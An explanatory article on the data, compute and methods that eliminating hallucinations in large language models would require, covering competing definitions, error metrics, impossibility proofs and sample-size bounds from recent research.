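# Data, compute and method requirements for eliminating hallucinations in large language models

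## What eliminating hallucinations would mean, and which resources are in question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some are wrong, and readers cannot tell which from the wording. Researchers use the term "hallucinations" for plausible false statements that a model presents as true.

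In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. "I don't know" would have been an abstention, which does not count as a hallucination.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can eliminate hallucinations in large language models, and about what data, computing power and methods that would require. Some of the disagreement is substantive, but some arises because people mean different things by "hallucination" and "eliminate".

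### Errors against the text and errors against the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The meaning "false about the world" spread later, as models became more capable.

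The same sentence can be wrong by one standard and right by the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character without a real address. The reply contradicts the supplied text but is true of the world. They propose naming the authoritative source before counting errors. For a summary of a company's earnings report, the authority is the report, and a summary is false if it describes a missed forecast as beaten. For the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the authority is the public record. A model that answers Haruki Murakami is hallucinating because Jon Fosse won, even if no supplied text contradicts the answer.

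Additions are harder to classify than contradictions. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. If the reference text doesn't give the date, the addition is a hallucination by the older standard, even though it may be correct when checked against real-world facts. They also treat creative writing separately, since a novelist who asks for an invented town wants the model to make one up.

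Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead count a statement as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. They treat falsehood about the world as a separate problem, which they call factuality. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is false, but by their definition it is not a hallucination. The distinction is useful to developers because outdated data and invented claims need different fixes, but it is less useful to the person who asked, who gets a false answer either way. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors holds under both definitions, because their proofs assume training data without errors, so a false statement can have no support in the data.

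Avoiding errors against supplied text also takes fewer resources, at least in the facts the model must already know, because the information is in the input. Most of the argument about data, model size and compute therefore concerns errors against the world, where the model must get the fact from elsewhere.

### Where a model's answers come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. No one marks the statements in that text as true or false. The model learns through small changes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up and store any facts it retains. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

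Engineers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why DeepSeek-V3, in ten trials, counted two or three Ds in the word instead of one. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. The total rises with the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it processes.

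In post-training, developers then use examples and rewards to shape how the model replies, including how it follows instructions, what tone it keeps, and whether it abstains or guesses when it is unsure.

A model answers closed-book when it relies on its parameters alone, without search or documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models this way on 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, with no access to tools. A model that can search depends less on its parameters, but it must still choose between guessing and abstaining when a search returns nothing usable.

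### Four goals under one name

People who argue about eliminating hallucinations may have any of four goals in mind.

1. The all-inputs goal: the model makes no false statement on any possible input.
2. The negligible-error goal: on the inputs that actually occur, the probability of a false statement is close to zero.
3. The abstention goal: the model gives no false answer, and it may abstain as often as it likes.
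4. The coverage goal: the model gives no false answer and still answers nearly everything.

The all-inputs goal covers strings that nobody will ever type and problems that no feasible computation can solve, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key. A model fails this goal if it answers even one such input falsely, though a user might never see an error. The negligible-error goal weights each input by how often people submit it, so whether a model meets it depends on who the users are. A model might meet it for schoolchildren's geography questions but fall far short for a tax lawyer's questions.

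The most common confusion is between the abstention goal and the coverage goal, and it makes compatible claims look contradictory. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers of the work by Kalai and colleagues, says hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. It also says accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody could determine the answers to some real questions. Both claims can be true because the first concerns the abstention goal and the second concerns a strict form of the coverage goal.

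### One hundred questions, two models

Measurement raises the same difficulty. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test that grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Kalai and colleagues concede that such a scheme is crude because it ignores how bad an error is and how firmly the model asserts it. The three grades are still enough to define four measures.

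In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, one model, the Guesser, answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. A second, the Abstainer, answers 45, gets 30 right and 15 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 55.

| Measure | Calculation | Guesser | Abstainer | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 70/100 = 70% | 30/100 = 30% | Guesser |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 30/100 = 30% | 15/100 = 15% | Abstainer |
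| Error rate when answering | wrong ÷ questions attempted | 30/100 = 30% | 15/45 = 33% | Guesser |
| Guessing rate | wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 30/30 = 100% | 15/70 = 21% | Abstainer |

Each model does better on two measures. The Guesser is the better choice for a buyer who wants as many right answers as possible, and narrowly better for one who wants to trust the answers it gives. The Abstainer is better for someone who is harmed by every false statement but not by a missing answer.

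Published figures are hard to compare because "hallucination rate" can refer to three of these measures. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the error rate. Jackson and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the guessing rate, with partly correct answers added to the denominator, and Bang and colleagues use it for the error rate when answering. Under these definitions, the Abstainer's hallucination rate is 15%, 21% and 33%, respectively.

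The guessing rate is the easiest measure to misread. It describes how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, not how often it gives users false answers. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has an error rate of 1% but a guessing rate of 100%, because it guessed on the only question it could not answer.

A low error rate can mislead too. Withholding a random half of the Guesser's answers would leave, on average, 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The error rate would fall from 30% to 15%, the same as the Abstainer's, without any improvement to the model or any judgement about which answers to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, make this objection to much of the research on abstention. They compare one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with another that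 answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has an error rate of 0.05% and the second 8%, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at equal coverage, where coverage is the share of questions that a model answers.

Accuracy has the opposite fault. It counts an abstention as a wrong answer, which gives developers a reason to build models that guess. Models with similar accuracy can also have very different error rates. By OpenAI's figures, one of its 2025 models had an accuracy of 24% and an error rate of 75%, while another had an accuracy of 22% and an error rate of 26%.

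### The model that always says "I don't know"

A third model replies "I don't know" to all 100 questions. Its accuracy, error rate and guessing rate are all zero. Its error rate when answering is undefined because it is zero divided by zero, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out for the general case in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. This model meets the abstention goal perfectly, yet a programmer could write it in one line of code, with no training data and practically no parameters or compute. It also meets the all-inputs and negligible-error goals as worded above, so any proof that those goals are impossible or resource-intensive must add a requirement that the model answer.

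A model that always abstains is useless, but it can outscore models that answer questions. Jackson and colleagues score models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model that always abstains would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which answers to show the user from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Under a rule that penalized mistakes heavily, the combined system still scored below constant abstention on one of their two question sets.

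Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it abstains on everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates, and it is of some use. For it to answer more questions, somebody has to add entries and make sure that they are true. Their proof that pretraining leads to errors does not apply to a model that always abstains, because it concerns models that reproduce the statistical pattern of their training text, and a model with a single reply does not do that.

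Whether hallucinations can be eliminated, and what resources it would take, therefore depends on how many questions the model must answer, and which ones. The Guesser, for example, has 70 right answers. To answer 60 questions without error, it needs only a reliable way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To answer 90 without error, it must also learn or look up at least 20 facts that it now gets wrong. A better method is therefore enough for up to 70 questions, but beyond that the model also needs more knowledge, and so more data, room in the parameters, training compute or access to documents.

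The main views on what stands in the way differ accordingly:

- No resources suffice, because any model that has to answer every possible input will answer some of them falsely, whatever its size and training.
- Enough good data suffices in principle, because with the right algorithm it can push the probability of error on the inputs that occur below any chosen level.
- Data, model size or training compute is the barrier, because a model cannot reliably state facts that its training text hardly mentions, that its parameters have no room for or that its training was too short to fix.
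- Methods are the barrier, because training and evaluation reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, even where the model could have recognized that it did not know.
- The price of checking is the barrier, because somebody or something has to establish which answers are true, and for many questions that costs far more than producing an answer.

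## The view that no amount of data or compute is enough

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no amount of data or compute is enough to eliminate hallucination. They rely on a proof, which can cover all possible inputs, because nobody can test a model on every input to show that it never errs. The proof assumes conditions that no real model has, with error-free training data, an unlimited supply of examples and any finite amount of training time. If hallucination is unavoidable even then, they argue, it is unavoidable for real models, which have less data and time and face a more complicated world.

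### A truth that defeats every model on a list

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any string of text and returns another after finitely many steps. They treat the truth as another computable function, which gives the one correct output for each input. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

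The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps.

1. List all possible inputs as question 0, question 1, question 2 and so on.
2. List the models. The list may be infinite, provided that a program could write it out entry by entry. A model gets a separate entry for each stage of its training, so the untrained version and the version after a million examples both appear.
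3. Enter each model's answer to each question in a table.
4. Define the truth so that the correct answer to question 0 differs from Model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from Model 1's, and so on down the diagonal.

The table below shows this for four hypothetical models that answer in whole numbers. Truth A adds 1 to each answer on the diagonal, which is in bold.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
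|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **2** | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Model 1 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 5 | **2** | 7 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Truth A | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Truth B | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Under Truth A, every model gets one question wrong and the other three right. One mistake may be negligible, so Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem, that each model can be made to fail on infinitely many questions. Truth B illustrates this. Its correct answer to question *k* is 1 more than the largest answer given by Models 0 to *k*. On question 2, Models 0, 1 and 2 answer 3, 3 and 2, so the correct answer is 4. Model 0 is therefore wrong on every question, Model 1 is wrong from question 1 onwards, and Model *k* is wrong from question *k* onwards. There are infinitely many questions, so each model makes infinitely many mistakes.

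Adding data or parameters only moves a developer from one row of the table to another. A group of models that vote on the answer is also a single row, as is a model instructed to check its own work. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by these methods.

The list can include every program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which Xu and colleagues say covers all existing language models. It cannot include every program that always returns an answer, because the altered diagonal would then be such a program too, but would be missing from the list. For an arbitrary model, they therefore list only that model's training stages and construct a truth that none of those stages matches, so the truth may differ from model to model.

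### Which comes first, the truth or the model

The construction sets the truth after the models have answered. In the real world, the facts come first. Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, was in autumn before anyone trained DeepSeek-V3. Also, for any one computable truth, there is a program that computes it and so gets every answer right. A model that isn't on the list could give all the answers in truth A.

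The theorem shows that no single training procedure can find whichever computable truth happens to hold. It does not show that every model must fail on the facts of this world. Xu and colleagues therefore state their practical conclusion for models used as "general problem solvers". Their example is ordering, as in rankings or chronologies. For any model, there is some ordering that it gets wrong on infinitely many comparisons, even after training on examples of that ordering.

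For a model that has to answer, the theorem rules out the all-inputs goal. It also rules out the coverage goal in the world that the proof constructs, where a model could avoid error only by abstaining on almost everything. The paper's definition and discussion differ on whether abstention escapes the theorem. The definition counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one. In the discussion, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers even some questions outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world, which is a much weaker claim than that it will be wrong in the actual one.

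The theorem doesn't give an error rate for the questions people ask. It shows that a model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, but nobody will ever type most of them. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the inevitability but dispute its practical importance.

Xu and colleagues also exempt models that draw on databases, search engines or other outside knowledge, because these models get information about the truth from a source other than training examples. Once a database has been compiled from the truth, the proof can no longer rely on a truth that contradicts the database. Xu and colleagues leave open whether this remedy works at the scale of real tasks.

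### Questions with a fixed answer that no program can always find

The objection about the order of events does not apply to the halting problem, because whether a computer program eventually stops or runs forever on a given input does not depend on what any model predicts. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

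*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what larger models cannot achieve, argues that a model that must answer yes or no to every halting question will be wrong on infinitely many. If it were wrong on only 1,000, say, someone could put the correct answers to those questions in a table and build a program that checks the table first and uses the model for everything else. That program would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Training can correct any particular error, but infinitely many will always remain.

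The survey argues that such questions come up in practice, for example when a programmer asks whether a loop will terminate. But the impossibility applies to deciding the question for all programs, and the answer is easy for many individual loops. A system can also avoid errors by abstaining. It could run the program for a million steps, report that it stops if it does, and otherwise reply "I don't know". That system would never be wrong, although it would never confirm that a program runs forever. The theorem therefore rules out the all-inputs goal for a model that must answer, and the coverage goal if the questions include all programs, but it does not give an error rate.

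Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, argue more broadly that every stage of a model's work, from data collection to the final fact-check, has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination. They reason that language models of the current type can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can tell, for every model and prompt, whether the reply will end. They conclude that a model cannot predict its reply or check it before writing it, and so may write anything, including falsehoods.

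The last two steps do not follow. A program that looks up a verified answer, and abstains when it finds none, gives no false answers, whether or not anyone can predict its replies. Developers can also limit a reply's length so that it always ends, then check it before a user sees it. Banerjee and colleagues argue separately against such checks, but they show only that no checker can correct every output on every possible input. They give no figure for the probability of error at any stage, so their claim is compatible with one error in ten answers or one in a trillion.

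Part of Banerjee and colleagues' case also depends on a broad definition of hallucination. They consider a model that outputs the claim that its training data omits some true facts. The claim is a hallucination if it is false, but they also count it as one if it is true, because nothing in the training data can verify it.

The demonstration is a prompt that asks for a five-word sentence, preceded by a notice that five words remain, preceded by a notice that ten words remain, and so on until no more notices fit. No finite text satisfies this request. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gave responses that didn't follow it. A reply that the task has no end would have been true, so the demonstration shows that these models attempted an impossible task, but it doesn't show that they had to attempt it.

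### Questions that would take too long

A program could solve some problems in principle but not within any realistic time. The simplest of several examples from Xu and colleagues is to list every string of length *n* that uses only two characters. There are 8 strings of length 3 but more than a quadrillion of length 50, so no model whose running time grows as a fixed power of *n* can list them all once *n* is large enough. A harder problem is deciding whether a statement of length *n* is provable in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison. This can take at least 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps, where *c* is a positive constant. A larger model of the same kind still fails on long enough inputs.

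Kalai and colleagues give the example of decryption. A message well encrypted with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all. More compute barely helps, because each extra bit in the key doubles the work, and a thousandfold increase in computing power makes up for only ten bits. Anyone who has the key can read the message at once, but a model without the key cannot get it from any amount of other text.

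Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid reply to a request for decryption, so a model can avoid this barrier completely by abstaining. A model can do better than abstain on some other hard problems, such as the subset-sum problem, which involves deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. With 100 numbers there are about 10^30 subsets to consider, but simple addition shows whether any one of them works. A model could answer whenever it found a subset that worked and abstain otherwise. The claim that no method solves every case of this problem quickly also rests on an unproven assumption, P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe.

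Hard questions make the all-inputs goal impossible, and also the coverage goal for users who ask many of them. How often they cause errors depends on what users ask. A company that wants the best possible delivery routes may ask hard questions every day, while someone who asks only for birthdays never will. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays were errors of this kind.

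### What a cautious generator leaves unsaid

When a model abstains, it loses answers that it could have given. Another group of theorems concerns a similar loss in programs that choose which statements to produce, without being asked questions.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" is an infinite set of strings, which can stand for all valid statements. Both players know a list of candidate languages, and the adversary secretly picks one. It reveals strings from that language one at a time, in any order, and after each one the generator must produce a new string. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the secret language.

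Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can always succeed, however the adversary orders the examples. Its errors eventually stop, although the proof sets no limit on how long that takes. The result is striking because earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that a learner cannot always work out which language the adversary picked.

The generator can succeed without identifying the language because it can produce only safe strings. Suppose the strings are whole numbers. One candidate language contains every number from 1 upwards. Each of the others contains every number up to some cut-off and only even numbers beyond it. If the adversary has revealed every number up to 1,000, the full language and the one with its cut-off at 1,000 both fit the evidence, so 1,001 may or may not be valid. A generator that produces only even numbers never errs, but if the full language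 is the true one, it never produces any odd numbers.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that if examples alone cannot identify the language, no generator in a large class can eventually cover all of it without invalid output. If examples can identify the language, some generator can do so. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar negative results.

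Full coverage is a severe requirement, and a slightly weaker one changes the conclusion. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) shows that a generator can be valid and still cover a substantial share of the language. If it produces one string for each one revealed, it can always cover half of it, and no generator can guarantee more. Even if the generator knew the language from the start, and so had no need for caution, the adversary could still claim about every second string by revealing it first. If the generator produces nine strings for each one revealed, the limit rises to 90%.

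Even a generator that covers half of all valid statements might cover almost none on a particular topic. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) therefore studies coverage within every sufficiently large region of the language. For some collections of candidate languages, the best coverage that can be guaranteed by this stricter measure is zero. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as they do in the numerical representations that language models use, the best possible coverage for one candidate language may require worse coverage for another. The designer must then choose which candidate languages to favour.

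These results rule out one form of the coverage goal, in which a system learns from valid examples alone and produces everything valid and nothing invalid. They do not rule out the abstention goal, because a narrow generator, like an abstaining model, leaves out whatever is in doubt. They also give no error rate, because the game involves no probabilities.

The crucial assumption is that nobody ever tells the generator that a statement is false, though real developers can do so in post-training. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), a follow-up by the Kalavasis group, leaves open which additional information would allow both validity and breadth. Karbasi and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2025, which suggests that labelled errors matter. No program can learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, but it becomes possible once experts supply labelled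 mistakes. The barrier here is the kind of data, so more correct examples would not remove it.

### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the obstacle in how a model assembles a single answer. He pictures the parts of a model as bidders in an auction. Each part holds some knowledge, and they compete to influence the reply. He wants the result to have four properties:

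- Truthful reporting: each part reports the knowledge it actually holds.
- Conservation: the answer carries no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- Participation: every part with relevant knowledge has a reason to contribute.
- Optimality: the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

According to his theorem, no method of combining the parts can guarantee all four when the parts compete over a fact that they all hold. The theorem relies on a result from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to get honest reports from people with private information. Suppose that neighbours must decide whether to buy a street lamp, and each knows only what the lamp is worth to them. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that if a rule makes honesty the best policy and always leads to the best decision, it cannot also guarantee that the payments add up to zero.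 Karpowicz replaces money with confidence, and the imbalance appears as confidence that no part of the model supplied.

Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has information about trade talks two countries held in February 2025, but not about the outcome. If it generates a claim that tariffs were cut by 15%, that claim is invented. "I don't have information about the outcome" is true but leaves out the information the model has about the talks. A reply that describes the talks and adds that the model has no information about the outcome is both true and informative, so it succeeds if the aim is to avoid false statements. His only objection is that users may find it less satisfying than the invention.

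The auction is an idealization that assumes separate parts with independent private knowledge. Karpowicz also proves a version of the theorem for parts that output probabilities. Suppose that two parts give the next word probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the model averages them to 50%. If the word is correct, the standard logarithmic measure of prediction error is 1 bit for the average, and 0.15 and 3.32 bits for the two parts, or 1.74 on average. The difference of 0.74 bits is an example of the imbalance in the theorem. It disappears if the parts agree, and its size doesn't depend on whether the word makes the sentence true or false.

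A revised text of the paper, which cites work from 2026, states these limits explicitly. It restricts the auction theorem to queries on which the parts compete, and it says that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer. In a further version for the architecture of current models, the imbalance is always present, but its size depends on how one divides the model into parts, even though the output stays the same. The theorem therefore rules out none of the four goals for eliminating hallucinations. Abstention keeps the answer truthful but sacrifices the other properties, and the paper does not estimate how often models make false statements.

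### From "infinitely many" to "pervasive"

The survey by Mohsin and colleagues presents the diagonal and halting arguments as proof that some error will remain at any scale. It concludes from the theorem on infinitely many failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". It also cites Karpowicz's theorem among the results from computability theory, although that theorem comes from mechanism design.

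That conclusion confuses a count with a rate. A model that erred only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would fail infinitely often, yet it would make seven mistakes in the first million questions. The survey's printed proof of the theorem also contains a slip. It assigns question *k* to the model whose number is the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1, and that remainder is always *k*. The proof therefore guarantees only one failure per model, although the construction by Xu and colleagues does establish infinitely many.

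The survey also treats abstention as a failure, saying that a model that declines to answer an undecidable question "reveals incompleteness". This is reasonable if the aim is a model that answers everything, but a user who only wants to avoid false statements loses nothing when the model abstains on whether a program will stop. The survey's other arguments from fundamental limits concern the finite capacity of models and the number of examples needed to learn arbitrary facts, but developers can build larger models and supply more examples. The survey also attributes hallucinations to flawed or incomplete data, evaluations that reward confident guesses, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, none of which is a limit of computation.

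## The view that enough good data would make hallucinations negligible

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang prove that enough correct training data, with a suitable algorithm, can reduce the probability of hallucination below any chosen level. This is the negligible-error goal, which concerns only inputs that actually occur. By their proof, nearly 10^35 question-answer pairs would be enough for questions of up to 20 characters.

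### What the theorem assumes

Suzuki and colleagues give every input a set of acceptable replies. A model hallucinates if its reply is outside that set, and its hallucination probability is the chance that it does so on an input drawn at random from those that users send. They assume every input has at least one acceptable reply, even if the question has no direct answer. For example, the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true could acceptably reply that the axioms don't settle it.

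The theorem has three further assumptions:

- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- The developer knows a limit on how many inputs exceed a given length, for example that at most 1% are longer than 20 characters.

Suzuki and colleagues concede that the first assumption is strong, but they say the argument would essentially hold despite some wrong answers if the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable. The third assumption is needed only to state in advance how much data is enough. Without it, some finite amount is still enough for any particular population of users.

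The theorem deliberately assumes nothing about grammar, meaning or the pattern of correct answers, because it responds to a diagonal argument about the worst-case ground truth.

### A program that memorizes everything

The proof uses an algorithm called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer. If a user sends exactly the same question, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns an empty reply. For example, if it has stored the answer to "Who wrote Emma?", it still returns an empty reply to "Who is the author of Emma?" Suzuki and colleagues use the algorithm only for the proof and do not recommend it.

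The program succeeds because any probability distribution over strings puts nearly all its weight on a finite number of them. If 99% of inputs have at most 20 characters, a large enough table can cover almost everything users ask.

The theorem counts an empty reply as a hallucination unless it happens to be acceptable. If the program replied "I don't know" instead, it would work like the question-and-answer database described earlier. It would never give a false answer, and more data would only increase the number of questions it could answer.

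### Infinitely many errors that users almost never see

The diagonal argument applies to every program, including the Rote Memorizer. Suzuki and colleagues strengthen it by dropping the requirement that a program could compute the truth, which lets them construct a single truth under which every possible program hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. Even under this truth, the memorizer's hallucination probability falls towards zero as its training data grows.

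Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose that half of all the questions users ask are question 0, a quarter are question 1, an eighth are question 2, and so on. Under Truth B in the earlier table, Model *k* is wrong on every question from number *k* onwards. Its error rate is then:

1/2^(*k*+1) + 1/2^(*k*+2) + 1/2^(*k*+3) + … = 1/2^*k*

Model 20 fails on infinitely many questions, but its error rate is about one in a million. For Model 40 it is about one in a trillion.

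Whether such a rate is negligible depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues appeal to Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a foundation of data compression, which shows that accepting a tiny probability of losing information allows shorter files. They grant that what counts as negligible may differ in other fields. At an error rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion questions a day would still give about a thousand false answers daily.

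### How many examples the memorizer needs

The appendix by Suzuki and colleagues gives a sufficient number *m* of question-answer pairs:

*m* = (*A*^(*n*+1) / *q*) × ln(*A*^(*n*+1) / 2*q*)

Here *A* is the number of characters in the alphabet, *n* is the length of the longest input that the table must cover, and *q* is the largest share of inputs that may be longer. The printed formula uses the symbol for the set of all possible strings instead of the alphabet, but that set is infinite, which would make the formula meaningless, and the end of the proof uses the alphabet. With *m* pairs, the hallucination probability is below 2*q*. Because the training data is a random sample, this bound is not certain, but it holds with a confidence of at least 1 − 2*q*.

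The derivation has four steps.

1. Ignore the inputs that are too long, which make up at most *q* of the total.
2. Ignore the rarest of the shorter inputs, up to another *q* in total. If there are *k* possible short inputs, each one that remains has a probability of at least *q*/*k*.
3. The chance that *m* random draws all miss a particular remaining input is at most e^(−*mq*/*k*). The chance that they miss at least one of the remaining inputs is at most *k* times that.
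4. Choose *m* large enough to bring this chance below 2*q*. The result is (*k*/*q*) × ln(*k*/2*q*), and the published formula rounds *k* up to *A*^(*n*+1).

Take an alphabet of 30 characters, which is enough for 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks. Let the table cover inputs of up to 20 characters, and let 1% of inputs be longer. Then *A*^(*n*+1) is 30^21, or about 1.05 × 10^31, and:

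*m* ≈ (1.05 × 10^31 / 0.01) × ln(1.05 × 10^31 / 0.02) ≈ 1.05 × 10^33 × 75.3 ≈ 7.9 × 10^34

This many pairs would guarantee an error rate below 2% with 98% confidence. Eight billion people each writing one pair every second would need about 300 quadrillion years to produce them. Even then, the table would cover "Who wrote Emma?" but not "When was Adam Kalai born?", which is too long at 25 characters. The next table shows how the requirement grows if 1% of inputs are always longer than the limit.

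| Longest input covered | Possible inputs | Sufficient pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 characters | 2.5 × 10^7 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| 10 characters | 6.1 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^19 |
| 20 characters | 3.6 × 10^29 | 7.9 × 10^34 |
| 25 characters | 8.8 × 10^36 | 2.3 × 10^42 |

The rounding in step 4 accounts for little of this. With the exact number of possible inputs, the figure for 20 characters falls to about 2.6 × 10^33.

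A better algorithm would not help much in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues prove that below a certain number of pairs, for every algorithm there is some set of correct answers and some population of users that make its average error rate at least half. For inputs of up to 20 characters, this threshold is above 10^29 pairs. The correct answers in the worst case follow no pattern, so an algorithm trained on at most half of the questions can only guess at the others. The sufficient amount is several hundred thousand times the threshold, but both grow exponentially with the length of the input.

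Suzuki and colleagues do not claim that real language models need such amounts. They conclude that developers have to use the properties of natural language, because otherwise they can do little better than the memorizer.

### Which regularities could shrink the number

Almost all 20-character strings are gibberish that nobody will send. In the derivation above, *k* can be the size of any set that contains all but 1% of inputs. If a million wordings cover 99% of questions, the requirement is (10^6 / 0.01) × ln(10^6 / 0.02), or about 1.8 billion pairs. A million wordings might be enough for a help desk for a single product, but users of a general assistant keep writing sentences that nobody has written before.

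A model needs even less data if it can recognize when differently worded questions mean the same thing, because it then needs examples of each fact rather than each sentence. It can also learn rules. A model that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen every sum, but birthdays follow no such rule, so the training data has to contain each one.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate how much such structure can reduce the number of examples needed. They assume that the rule determining which answers are correct is on a known, finite list. If the list has *R* rules, reaching an error rate of *ε* takes roughly log2(*R*)/*ε* correct examples, whatever the length of the questions.

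Their algorithm starts by giving every rule a weight of 1. It then repeats three steps for each training question:

1. It gives the answer accepted by the rules with the greatest total weight.
2. It sees one correct answer, which may differ from its own. Nobody tells it whether its own answer was also correct.
3. It deletes every rule that rejects the answer it was shown, and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects its own answer.

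The total weight never rises, because the weight added in step 3 never exceeds the weight deleted. The true rule is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the algorithm makes a mistake. That weight cannot exceed the starting total of *R*, so the algorithm makes at most log2(*R*) mistakes, or 10 with 1,024 rules. A simple majority vote among the surviving rules makes at least 511 mistakes on some lists of the same length, so the algorithm matters as well as the data.

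Suppose the rule is a neural network with a billion parameters of 32 bits each. The list then has up to 2^(32 billion) rules, and an error rate of 2% requires roughly 1.6 trillion examples, ignoring constant factors. This is far fewer than 10^35, but the algorithm has to keep a weight for every rule, which no computer could do for a list that long. Someone also has to know that a network of that size can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

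Standard training does not always benefit from the same structure. Developers usually train a model to make the example answers in its data as probable as possible, which is called maximizing likelihood. Joshi and colleagues give an example with two possible rules. Under the first, only "0" is a correct answer to any question, and under the second, both "0" and "1" are correct. If the first rule is true, every example answer is "0", which also fits the second rule. A model trained this way may therefore answer "1" to a question it has not seen, however many examples it has.

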